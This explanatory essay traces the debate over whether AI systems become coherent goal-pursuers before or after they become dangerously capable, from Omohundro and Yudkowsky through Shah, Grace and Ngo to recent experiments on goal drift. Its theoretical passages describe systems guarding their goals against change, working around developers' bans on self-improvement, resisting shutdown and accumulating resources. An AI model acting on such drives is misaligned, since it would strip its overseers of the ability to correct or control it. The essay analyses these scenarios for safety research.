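# Whether dangerous AI capability arrives before or after AI systems become coherent

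## The question, and what “coherent” means in it

Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe describe a very capable system that pursues a single, fixed, slightly wrong goal. In the stock illustration, a company asks such a system to maximise paperclip production, and the system overthrows governments because they stand in the way of making more paperclips. For this to happen, the system must be powerful, and it must also keep the paperclip goal in every situation it meets. Researchers call this second property coherence, meaning the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of preferences and beliefs. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest animals on the planet, are not very coherent. They change their objectives and sabotage themselves, and he doubted that a smart machine had to be more coherent.

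Let T_d be the time when AI systems gain dangerous capability, and T_c the time when they become coherent. Dangerous capability means enough ability, in one system or in many together, to cause a catastrophe if that ability serves the wrong ends. The question is which time comes first, and by how much.

If T_c comes first, the first system able to cause a catastrophe would already have settled goals, and the arguments about a single-minded optimiser would apply to it in full. Developers would need to get those goals right beforehand, but they could practise on weak coherent systems.

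If T_d comes first and the gap is long, the early disasters would look more like industrial accidents or misuse than like a machine carrying out a plan. Preparation would rely on containment and monitoring, and people might use the interval to have the incoherent systems help align the coherent ones that follow, meaning give them the goals their developers intend.

Dangerous capability and coherence might also arrive in the same generation of systems, before anyone has experience with either. Safeguards would then have to be ready in advance, and lessons from weaker, less coherent systems might not carry over.

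Not everyone who worries about AI expects the first order. In the forum discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter was planning for AIs about as messy as humans, “at least at first”, and hoped to use them to end the period of acute risk.

### Utility, expected utility and the money pump

The strictest idea of coherence comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the subject, uses fruit. Say an apple is worth 1 to some agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. The unit is arbitrary, since doubling all three numbers would leave every choice as it was. Now someone offers to take the agent's apple and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility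 of the offer is the value of each outcome times its probability, added up:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75

Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the agent should trade. An expected-utility maximizer makes every choice this way, using the same scale of values.

The usual argument for why an agent would have to behave like that is that otherwise it can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with less and nothing gained. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an example with taxis and credits the original argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for the ride. Once there, it would rather be in San Jose, and pays another $50. In San Jose, it finds that it prefers Berkeley, and pays $50 to go back. It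 is now where it started but $150 poorer, and because its preferences haven't changed, it may well make the same trip again.

No single leg of the trip looks foolish, but no set of numbers can describe the three preferences together. San Francisco would have to score above Berkeley, San Jose above San Francisco, and Berkeley above San Jose, which puts Berkeley above itself. Any of the six possible rankings of the cities would stop the loss equally well. The argument therefore restricts how preferences fit together but not what they are about, so a paperclip maximizer easily meets the requirement.

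Contradictions among gambles are harder to spot. Many people would take a sure $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, and many of them would also take a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has zero utility, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of one and five million, the first choice requires u(1) > 0.9 × u(5). The second requires 0.09 × u(5) > 0.1 × u(1), which is the same as 0.9 × u(5) > u(1). These cannot both be true. Arbital turns this contradiction, a form of the Allais paradox, into a money pump. Two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99; the $1 million gamble pays on 90 to 99 and the $5 million gamble on 91 to 99. The agent starts with the first gamble and pays a penny to switch to the second. If the tens digit then comes up 9, the agent faces the choice between a sure million and a 90% chance of five, so it pays a second penny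 to switch back.

These arguments assume that the agent consistently wants money even though its preferences among cities are circular, and that someone makes it the right offers in the right order. People also sometimes read too much into them. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it had a utility function, but *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* states explicitly that this does not prove the agent represents utilities internally. The early case for coherent AI also depended on a separate claim, that optimization pressure (training, selection, design or self-correction that removes behaviour scoring worse than an available alternative) would rid AI systems of money pumps.

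### Several properties under one word

Avoiding money pumps is only one meaning of coherence. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by coherence. He tried to clarify the question by phrasing it in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matches a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Raters who judged coherence still often gave quite different rankings, while those who judged intelligence largely agreed, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that the coherence raters had interpreted the question differently. Discussions of coherence need to separate at least four properties.

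Preference consistency means that a system's stated or revealed preferences contain no cycles or contradictions. Checking for it requires more than one test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for a range of models, so cycles were rare. The same models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change how an agent chooses between the first two.

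A system can also rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or the adoption of different policies. For each model they fitted a ranking to some of the choices, and the rankings predicted the remaining choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition, in which a winning entry would lead a sponsor to fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons,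 so the tasks and judging could detect differences in effort. The experiment covers only the quality of writing, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which preferences did predict donation advice and refusals. Still, a consistent ranking in one setting is weak evidence that the system will pursue the outcomes it ranks highly in another. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) similarly argues that a utility function that fits a fixed list of choices may not extend to new cases.

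The paperclip story depends most on goal stability, which means pursuing the same ends across contexts and over time. In their *Technical Report* on the opposite tendency, goal drift, Arike and colleagues (2025) measured how far language-model agents depart from their instructed objective, and found some drift in every agent they tested. Newer agents drift less, but still drift in some conditions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock-trading job while messages from colleagues and the news pushed them towards cutting emissions instead. The newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had them continue for 10 rounds from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and several picked up the drift. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason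 before answering usually identified the right goal but still struggled to pursue it. In a related test, models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the green ones they had inherited. Some of this may be confusion over the instructions, since a more explicit prompt greatly helped one of the models.

Many people are stable in what they pursue without having consistent preferences. Economists routinely get subjects to state circular preferences in the laboratory, even though those subjects have pursued their careers for decades.

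A system's preferences may also conflict with each other. The simplest model of an inconsistent chooser is one true ranking plus random noise. Under that model, a system that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that every language model it covers breaks this rule on every dataset, by more than noise around any single ranking could explain. The alternative in its title is that one model has several rankings. A system can be free of such conflict at any given moment and still lack stable goals, as with an assistant that wholeheartedly serves whatever instruction came last.

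The remaining property is consistency between repeated attempts at the same task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on this property. The measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a mistake the model makes every time. A system can be consistent in this sense and incoherent in the others, or the reverse. Suppose a system settles each choice by a majority vote of three internal drives, which rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The system gives the same answers in a thousand runs, yet anyone can money-pump it in every one. Conversely, an agent might aim at the same result on every attempt but fail in a different way each time. Its errors would be highly incoherent in this sense even though its goal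 was perfectly stable.

A critical forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes the objection with a cruder example, a broken model that scores as fully coherent because it always returns the same answer, whatever the input. One of the paper's authors replied to the post that the word alone had caused confusion and that “cross-sample error-consistency” would have been more precise. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* goes further and divides error-incoherence into at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

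### Relative and absolute coherence

Another commenter in the same discussion drew a distinction that applies to all of these meanings. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the total coordinated effort the system can put towards a task.

A company can become more capable as it grows while becoming less coherent. The commenter's example was Google, which was probably more coherent with fewer than ten employees than it is now. Ten people in a room know what the others are doing. A company of many thousands will have teams that duplicate each other's work or pull in opposite directions, and an outsider could name many easy improvements. But it can also carry out projects that the ten people could not have begun. Sohl-Dickstein had raised the same possibility as a caveat to his own argument,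 with a rough formula in which effective capability is about equal to total capability times the fraction of it that the system applies coherently. A system with 100 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effective capability of 80, while one with 1,000 units that applies only 30% has 300.

The absolute sense seems to matter more for how dangerous a system is. The commenter imagined a young civilisation of orcas choosing its neighbours. A nematode may be more coherent than a human in the relative sense, and a human more coherent than the first AI that is much smarter than people, yet the orcas would be safest next to the nematode. Another participant argued that solving new problems through long chains of steps already requires holding together over time, and that AI companies are training for that ability. If this is right, absolute coherence arrives more or less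 together with dangerous capability, at least for catastrophes that take many coordinated steps. That would leave open whether systems that capable will also have stable goals of their own and parts that do not work against each other.

### Why neither date need be a single date

These properties all come in degrees, so T_c depends on the threshold one chooses. It also depends on the system. In trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the original goal after inheriting a record of drift away from it, while other models from roughly the same period did not.

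The trend towards consistency in more capable models also looks firmer for everyday questions than for professional work tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares how often models of different ability produce preference cycles. Across 20 models and a set of questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the weaker models, though, tend to pick an option because of its position on the page, which generates cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* treats the figures that include these models as more representative, which is reasonable because a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever the cause. Without the models that did this most strongly, the correlation was still −0.60 on the Quora questions, but on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, it was −0.25 across 13 models, too weak to distinguish from no relationship.

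T_d divides in the same way. A system might be able to break into well-defended computer networks years before it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. A large group of agents might be dangerous before any one of them is, and the group could be more or less coherent than its members. One developer's agents could therefore pass T_d in computer security while their goals still drift, and another developer's system could hold a steady goal in a field where it cannot yet do much harm.

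## 2007–2017: why powerful systems were expected to be coherent already

In the first detailed arguments about coherence in AI, T_c came no later than T_d, because whatever made a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe would also have removed its inconsistencies. Steve Omohundro argued this in 2007 and 2008 for systems that improve themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later extended the argument on Arbital to systems shaped by any sufficiently strong process. Both wrote before today's large language models existed, but Yudkowsky allowed an exception for a kind of AI that resembles those models in several ways.

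### Omohundro: a self-improving system repairs itself

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a system that rewrites itself would become easier to predict with each version. Whatever design it started from, self-improvement would push it towards the expected-utility maximizer of microeconomic theory.

Economists had derived the expected-utility maximizer from axioms, but in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) acknowledged that an AI with a complicated history might not obey any particular list of axioms. He restated the theorems in terms of wasted resources. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He called anything that uses these resources with no benefit, from the system's own point of view, a vulnerability. An agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as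 an expected-utility maximizer. Circular preferences are one kind of vulnerability, but he thought mistakes about probability mattered much more. Suppose an agent mistakenly gives a horse a 60% chance of winning and also a 60% chance of losing. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the horse wins and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it loses. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents on every race.

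Omohundro argued that animals and people have many vulnerabilities because evolution removes only the mistakes that actually come up. He remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, the birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, made the same point about markets, which penalize only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that examines its own design can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and it has a reason to remove each one unless the repair would take too many resources.

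The same incentive applies to how a system divides resources among its parts. Suppose one more unit of memory would add 3 to a system's expected utility and one more unit of processing would add 2. Moving a unit of hardware from processing to memory would then raise expected utility by about 1, and further moves would keep raising it until the two marginal gains were equal. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle. A system that followed it would become more coherent in the relative sense described earlier, because small rearrangements of its parts would no longer help.

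He also expected goals to become stable. A designer may bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, or give it two goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, without saying how to weigh them. A system that foresees its own later modifications has a reason to settle such questions early, because its successors can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) added that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from change. One exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, is an agent that deliberately adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and shows the change to its rivals to make its threats credible.

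Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His argument therefore assumes that the system is already goal-directed and that self-improvement only has to make its preferences consistent. The definition is a worse fit for the language models in Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment, whose rankings did not affect their effort. It is not obvious that such a system would ever start making its preferences consistent.

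The self-repair argument is also weaker on timing than it first appears. To repair itself, a system has to model its own workings, predict what a change will do, and make the change without damaging anything else. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described rational systems as “a kind of attracting surface” for systems undergoing self-improvement, and expected a system to aim for nearly optimal rationality once it had become powerful enough. On this account, systems become powerful before they become coherent. For coherence to arrive before dangerous capability (T_c before T_d), AI systems would have to become able to redesign themselves well before they could cause a catastrophe. If they gained both abilities at the same time, the repair would have to be fast enough that the delay before coherence didn't matter.

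Capable systems might also choose not to redesign themselves. Omohundro noted that a modification that subtly changed a system's goals would be a disaster by the system's current standards, but he expected systems to study themselves carefully and then go ahead. Salib (2026) disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

### Yudkowsky: any strong optimization will do

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that optimization can make a system appear coherent even if the system does not repair itself. It starts from the same observation, that incoherence causes losses, as it does for the traveller who pays for circular taxi rides. It then assumes that strong and general optimization removes losses when a better alternative is easy to find. A system that plans ahead would see the waste and avoid it. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever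 behaviour earns reward, would favour a version that kept its money, and so would selection among competing designs. The programmers might also notice the loss and fix the problem.

None of these processes has to be directed at rationality or rely on any theorem about it. Even an agent with a jumble of shifting drives can recognise that it has wasted money. Yudkowsky took this to imply that weak agents would start out incoherent and grow more coherent with further optimization, so that advanced agents would be coherent.

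The words “strong” and “general” matter here. Suppose a company trains an assistant only on tasks that finish within one session and scores each session separately. The assistant's choices on Tuesday might undo its choices on Monday without lowering its score. Arbital allows for such cases. If some form of optimization can produce a very capable agent but reliably overlooks a particular incoherence, the agent may keep that incoherence. Yudkowsky added the condition that the agent must also overlook the incoherence when it tries to improve itself. The assistant in the example could notice the wasted work in its records and start keeping notes.

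### Coherent as far as humans can tell

Yudkowsky thought no agent with limited computing power could be perfectly coherent, and he drew a more modest conclusion. His example uses the rule of probability that A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and B are both true, where B is a lemma that makes A much easier to prove. Thinking about B raises the agent's confidence in A, and it answers 40%.

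The two answers break the rule, although the agent has only thought for longer and has received no new evidence about the world. It also never holds the contradictory beliefs at the same time, because if someone asked about A again after mentioning the lemma, the agent might now answer 50%.

A bookmaker who knew about the lemma could still make money from this. He first pays the agent 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. He then mentions the lemma and charges the agent 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. The agent is now 10 cents down and cannot win it back, because its ticket pays only when the bookmaker's ticket also pays. To rule out every such loss, the agent would have to foresee the effect of every lemma it had not yet thought of.

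Yudkowsky considered two ways to rescue the claim. The first was that advanced agents might exactly follow some standard of rationality for limited reasoners, which would cover uncertainty about mathematics as well as about the world. He found this plausible, but nobody could yet say what the standard was, so he rested the practical conclusions on the second, which was that humans will not be able to predict any specific large incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent. He argued that the agent can foresee any mistake simple enough for a human to foresee, and that a mistake big enough for a human to care about hurts the agent enough to be worth fixing. The bookmaker's trick fails against such an agent because the agent has already thought of any lemma the bookmaker could think of.

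A predictable incoherence could persist if the agent lost nothing by it, but then nobody could exploit it. Arbital also allows that some unknown alternative to probability theory and decision theory might work better than both and look incoherent by their standards. Yudkowsky therefore advised against any plan for safe AI that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent in the usual sense.

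This version of coherence depends on who is observing the system. A system could be full of inconsistencies that a cleverer system could exploit and still count as coherent if people couldn't find them. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* summarises a separate Arbital page on this kind of comparison: “smarter than you” is vague, while never making a mistake that you could predict is more specific. On that reading, a system starts to appear coherent at roughly the point where it outthinks people in every area. T_d could come much earlier, because a system might be able to break into power stations while an ordinary user could still predict that it would contradict itself about train times.

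The argument also gives little reason to expect stable goals, since it rules out only predictable waste. Omohundro's point about protecting the utility function would provide such a reason, but it applies only to an agent that already cares about its future goals.

### Two routes to an optimized agent

*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* applies only to agents that have been through enough optimization. Arbital's companion thesis, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, is that any agent with enough cognitive power to affect whether humanity survives will meet this condition. Yudkowsky gave two ways this could happen. The process that produced the agent may already have optimized it, since practical ways of making powerful agents tend to involve a lot of optimization. If not, the agent may optimize itself once it is that powerful. Either route is enough, so a sceptic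 has to rule out both. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* later listed the same two routes and added that coherent agents would have an advantage over others.

According to a later forum comment, Yudkowsky gave the companion thesis a probability of 75%, which is less certain than the tone of his page might suggest. The number no longer appears on the mirror of Arbital or in the LessWrong copy that Yudkowsky and Bagiński edited. The Arbital project closed in 2017, and according to a comment under the import announcement, the mirror lacks the site's probability features, which may partly explain why the number is missing.

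Nothing in the surviving pages shows how he arrived at 75%, but a simple calculation shows how two doubtful routes could produce it. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of holding, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the other. The chance that at least one holds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose instead that the routes either both succeed or both fail, perhaps because a developer careful enough to block one would also block the other. Then the second route adds nothing, and the chance stays at 50%. The actual chance is probably between 50% and 75%, though it could be higher if the failure of one route made the other more likely to succeed. For instance, an agent that came out of training with many flaws would have more to gain from fixing itself.

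Only the first route makes the agent highly optimized by the time it becomes powerful. On the second, the agent reaches the relevant level of power and optimizes itself "afterwards". If the routes are independent and each has a 50% chance, the 75% consists of a 50% chance that optimization came before power and a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the first route failed and the agent optimized itself later. In that 25%, T_d comes before T_c, if only by as long as the self-repair takes. Yudkowsky's number is therefore too high as an estimate that coherence comes first, and it should be lowered further for the chance that a highly optimized agent is still visibly incoherent.

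Readers also had trouble with the terms. On the thesis's Arbital page, a commenter asked for examples of strong, general optimization pressures, and wondered whether the phrase meant that selection pushed towards the same target for many generations, along many axes at once, or towards being a general optimizer. In the forum discussion that mentions the 75%, another participant said that on an intuitive reading the thesis was at least 95% likely, because nobody stumbles on a powerful agent by chance, and could not see why Yudkowsky's own counterexample counted as one.

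### Power from known algorithms

The counterexample is a system that becomes powerful by running well-understood algorithms with enormous amounts of computing, and whose developers prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes one that runs methods “akin to deep learning” on Google's or Amazon's computers and can solve protein folding and design nanotechnology, while people constantly monitor what it is working on. Yudkowsky thought many alignment problems would be much simpler with such a system, because its designers could continue to understand it.

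The forum participant's difficulty was that known algorithms are often highly optimized already. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, is a standard and extremely efficient method for finding the shortest route through a network. That doesn't quite refute the counterexample, since people can refine a route-finding algorithm without removing anything like a circular preference from the agent that uses it. But it leaves unclear how much optimization the exception allows, and deep learning makes the problem worse because researchers write the learning algorithm, which then optimizes the neural network for months.

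Yudkowsky considered the second route harder to block, because a system could take it without access to its own code. People can't rewrite their brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic better than their brains allow, so they built calculators. A system whose way of thinking differs greatly from how it would like to think might do something similar with whatever tools it has, and its developers would have to catch each attempt. Omohundro had expected the same thing in 2008. He considered developers who lock a system out of its own machine code, or make it feel a kind of nausea at the thought of changing itself. He thought trying to stop self-improvement was hopeless, because a capable system would treat either measure as a problem to solve, for example by building another agent to run the improved program.

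If these arguments are right, the exception may not last. But they concern a system that already wants to think differently and can plan around its supervisors, and a developer could have a powerful, incoherent system for some time before it reached that stage. The exception would also face competition from systems that improve themselves. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that it was unknown whether a system that gave up the gains from self-improvement could be the first to reach a decisive level of capability. He gave this as one reason why MIRI did not limit its research to such designs.

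### How far language models fit

Today's language models match much of the description. Developers train them with well-understood methods, chiefly gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's weights to reduce its error. Much of their ability comes from the scale of computing and data. An ordinary model does not change its own weights while people use it. A commenter on Arbital objected that self-modification did not differ meaningfully from AI systems doing AI design. Someone replied that a network in training could be called “improving itself”, but that people still understand the algorithm that is doing it.

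The same reply, though, depended on people both knowing the algorithm and being able to read the system's internal representations well enough to monitor its thoughts. Researchers understand how a language model is trained far better than what it has learned, so a model can meet the exception's formal conditions without providing much of the safety that made the exception attractive.

It is harder to say whether training has already taken these models down the first route. Much of training consists of predicting text written by people, who contradict themselves, so a model that predicts it well has to reproduce some of the contradictions. This looks like the loophole that Yudkowsky allowed for, since the process can produce a highly capable system while still rewarding it for imitating incoherence. Reinforcement learning on tasks is closer to what he had in mind. A model that repeatedly undoes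 its own work will finish fewer tasks, so training will tend to remove the habit. It will do much less to remove a circular preference that never affects a score. One would then expect models to stay coherent through a long programming job but still give inconsistent answers about what they value. Later writers questioned how strong the pressure toward coherence is even where it applies.

The ban on building other agents now fits worst. The newsletter Turing Post describes a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions in which AI agents post-train other models, which means they carry out the training that follows a model's initial training. The researchers treat following an existing training plan as one level of an agent's ability. An agent at that level is already helping to make another AI system, which the exception forbids.

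But Omohundro described a system that examines itself and removes whatever wastes resources by its own standards, and breaking the condition is not enough to start that process. An agent told to post-train another model works towards a score that a person chose, so the new model will lose only the inconsistencies that lower that score.

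## 2018–2023: from a proof of coherence to a pressure towards it

By the late 2010s, a shortened version of the coherence argument was circulating without the conditions that Arbital had attached to its claim that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. According to this version, a superintelligent system will follow the principles of rationality and therefore maximize expected utility, so it will gather power and resources and end up killing everyone. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah later recalled, in the comments on an AI Impacts post, that he used to hear arguments amounting to this fairly often.

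Shah showed in 2018 that the short version of the argument fails, because coherence does not follow logically from intelligence. If it did, coherence could not arrive later than dangerous capability. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 with a weaker claim, that incoherent systems are under pressure to become coherent. That pressure could act quickly or slowly, so it became an open question whether coherence or dangerous capability would arrive first.

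### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, started from an agent's policy, the complete rule for what it does after any possible history of events. For any policy at all, he could write down a utility function that the policy maximizes. Let h be the history so far and a an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

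A robot that does nothing except twitch scores 10 on this function over ten steps, and a robot that departed from the pattern even once would score 9 or less. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect expected-utility maximizer, and nobody can money-pump it, because it has no other goal. The traveller who paid $150 to circle between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose can be defended in the same way. The traveller may enjoy the round trip, like a tourist who buys one ticket to Paris and another home.

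Shah's construction works because the utility function covers whole histories. Expected-utility theory is more restrictive if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, since the traveller then ends up in the same city with less money. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots. People also care about the past. Someone may want to have kept a promise, for example, and a snapshot may not show whether they did. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that a real agent never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is a few hours older and remembers the trip, so even if outcomes are snapshots, one can always say that the second choice differed from the first.

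Shah distinguished this kind of coherence from goal-directedness, which means reliably acting to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. Goal-directed systems resist shutdown and accumulate resources, and a robot that only twitches does neither. A slightly wrong utility function also need not be disastrous. If it mistakenly assigns the highest utility to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, maximizing it would only cause him to stub his toe.

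Shah thought a twitching robot could, in principle, be intelligent. It might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately while those predictions have no effect on what it does. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people and their methods that can't be derived from a theorem about rational choice.

His argument also removes the question of timing, at least for coherence in this sense. If every policy maximizes something, then every machine, even a thermostat, has been coherent since it was made, and T_c is always in the past. T_c is informative only if coherence is something a system can lack. Ngo concluded similarly in the comments on the AI Impacts post that a purely behavioural account of expected-utility maximization applies to every agent, so it cannot explain what makes some agents goal-directed.

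### Grace's reply: conflict inside the system

Grace accepted that a coherent system could logically behave in any way. In her post for AI Impacts, she argued that this matters less than it seems, because AI forecasts are about what is probable. A consideration can make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out.

She also denied that a system is coherent just because an observer can rationalize its behaviour. She compared two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other couple cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's choice. The cars look identical from the street, but one would expect the second to drive off eventually, once the couple settle the argument. Likewise, whether an AI system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce its behaviour, and a conflict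 among them is a reason to expect the behaviour to change.

Her more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It first offers to pay $5 a week, then agrees to raise this to $7 to add morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The original membership would have cost $1 less and had no evening restriction, so the user loses at least $1 a week.

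An outside observer could justify each step by supposing that the program likes agreeing to offers, or that it would rather talk to the sales bot than end the conversation. But if the program actually wants the user to have a membership, wants the membership to be a good one, and wants the user to keep their money, and it weighs these wants differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

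Grace thought such losses could make systems more coherent through self-reform, through the process that produces them, or through competition from more coherent systems. Yudkowsky had named the first two routes. Grace worked out only self-reform in any detail and expected the other two to be similar.

The routes probably differ in timing, though. A developer can correct the gym program long before the program could correct itself, so pressure from developers can begin well before T_d. Competition also requires no insight from the system, but it works only as fast as customers switch products or companies fail.

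Grace then argued that reform would usually make a system more goal-directed as well. If a creature will trade a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, reform is more likely to settle the rate at twelve than to give the creature an unrelated desire. It will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less effort getting it. Similarly, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans would get further with any one of them. Grace offered this as a guess, and it depends on where the system starts. A program that starts out pursuing money or clicks will probably end up pursuing them more shrewdly, and very few starting points lead to the twitching robot.

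### When a repair isn't worth making

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also mainly by Grace, lists conditions that must hold before a system acts on an incentive to become more coherent. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many hard-to-inspect preferences. The realistic loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The system must respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, rather than by concluding that losing the money was fine because every trade was good. It must also be able to alter its own preferences.

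The gym program could fail any of these conditions, and the size of the loss is the easiest to quantify. Suppose that finding and fixing the fault and checking that nothing else has broken would cost $80, and that the user will keep the membership for a year. The fault would waste $52 in that time, $28 less than the cost of the repair, so a sensible program would leave it alone. Shah had made the same allowance in 2018, noting that a powerful agent might not fix a failure of coherence if fixing it was not worth the trouble.

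Now suppose the developer has sold the program to 10,000 people and every copy makes the same mistake. The combined loss is $10,000 a week, so the same $80 repair pays for itself on the first day. The makers of a widely used system can therefore have a strong reason to fix a fault that wouldn't be worth fixing in a single copy. But they will fix the losses that appear in the accounts. They might also choose a cheaper remedy, such as a rule against accepting evening discounts. That would stop this loss, but the inconsistent weighing would remain and could still cause problems elsewhere.

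Grace did not claim to know how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still make the contradictory choices between gambles that the Allais paradox describes. According to the AI Impacts page, the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

However, as Grace acknowledged in a note to her post, the human record may be a poor guide to machines. Well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The strength of the pressure towards coherence depends on how hard it is to reform an agent with the tools available, and a developer can retrain a model far more easily than anyone can change a species. Other forces may also have kept people inconsistent. Hypocrisy can benefit a social animal, for example, and an AI system might or might not have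 the same incentive.

### What Shah and Ngo made of it

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He thought her argument worked if one assumes from the start that a system cares about things, and fairly simple ones. He was disputing the earlier step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". He still doubted that step for a superintelligent expert system, or for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before.

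Grace then distinguished weakly having goals (some drive towards something at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). The two agreed that coherence arguments describe a pull from weak goals towards strong ones, and that this pull probably vanishes for a system with no goals. They also agreed that nobody knew how strong it was in between. It might be substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or weak until the system is close to maximizing expected utility.

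If the pull towards coherence is strong from the beginning, T_c could follow soon after the first systems with weak goals. If it is strong only near the end, AI systems might spend years gaining capability while their goals are still half-formed.

Ngo was less satisfied, and objected in the comments on the AI Impacts post that Grace had moved from behaviour to internal preferences without explaining what an internal preference is. In one of her notes, she suggested that it might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this again describes behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video-game character, who dies when the number reaches zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to real health, but it doesn't follow that a living person has health points.

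Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought a theory of health points would be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide how to prioritize patients. Ngo agreed that it could help with that, but he didn't expect it to help someone design an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolic pathways. He thought designing AI in terms of utilities was a similar mistake.

Ngo's objection weakens Grace's argument most where she needs to know in advance which conflicts a system contains. It does not affect her gym example in practice, because the developer can see the wasted dollar without any theory of preferences. A visible loss by the developer's own standards is enough to create pressure from the developer. That pressure produces a system that serves those standards better, but the system could still be far from having consistent goals of its own.

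### Avoiding losses without maximizing utility

Grace assumed that a system which removed all its predictable losses would end up maximizing expected utility. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that no theorem establishes this.

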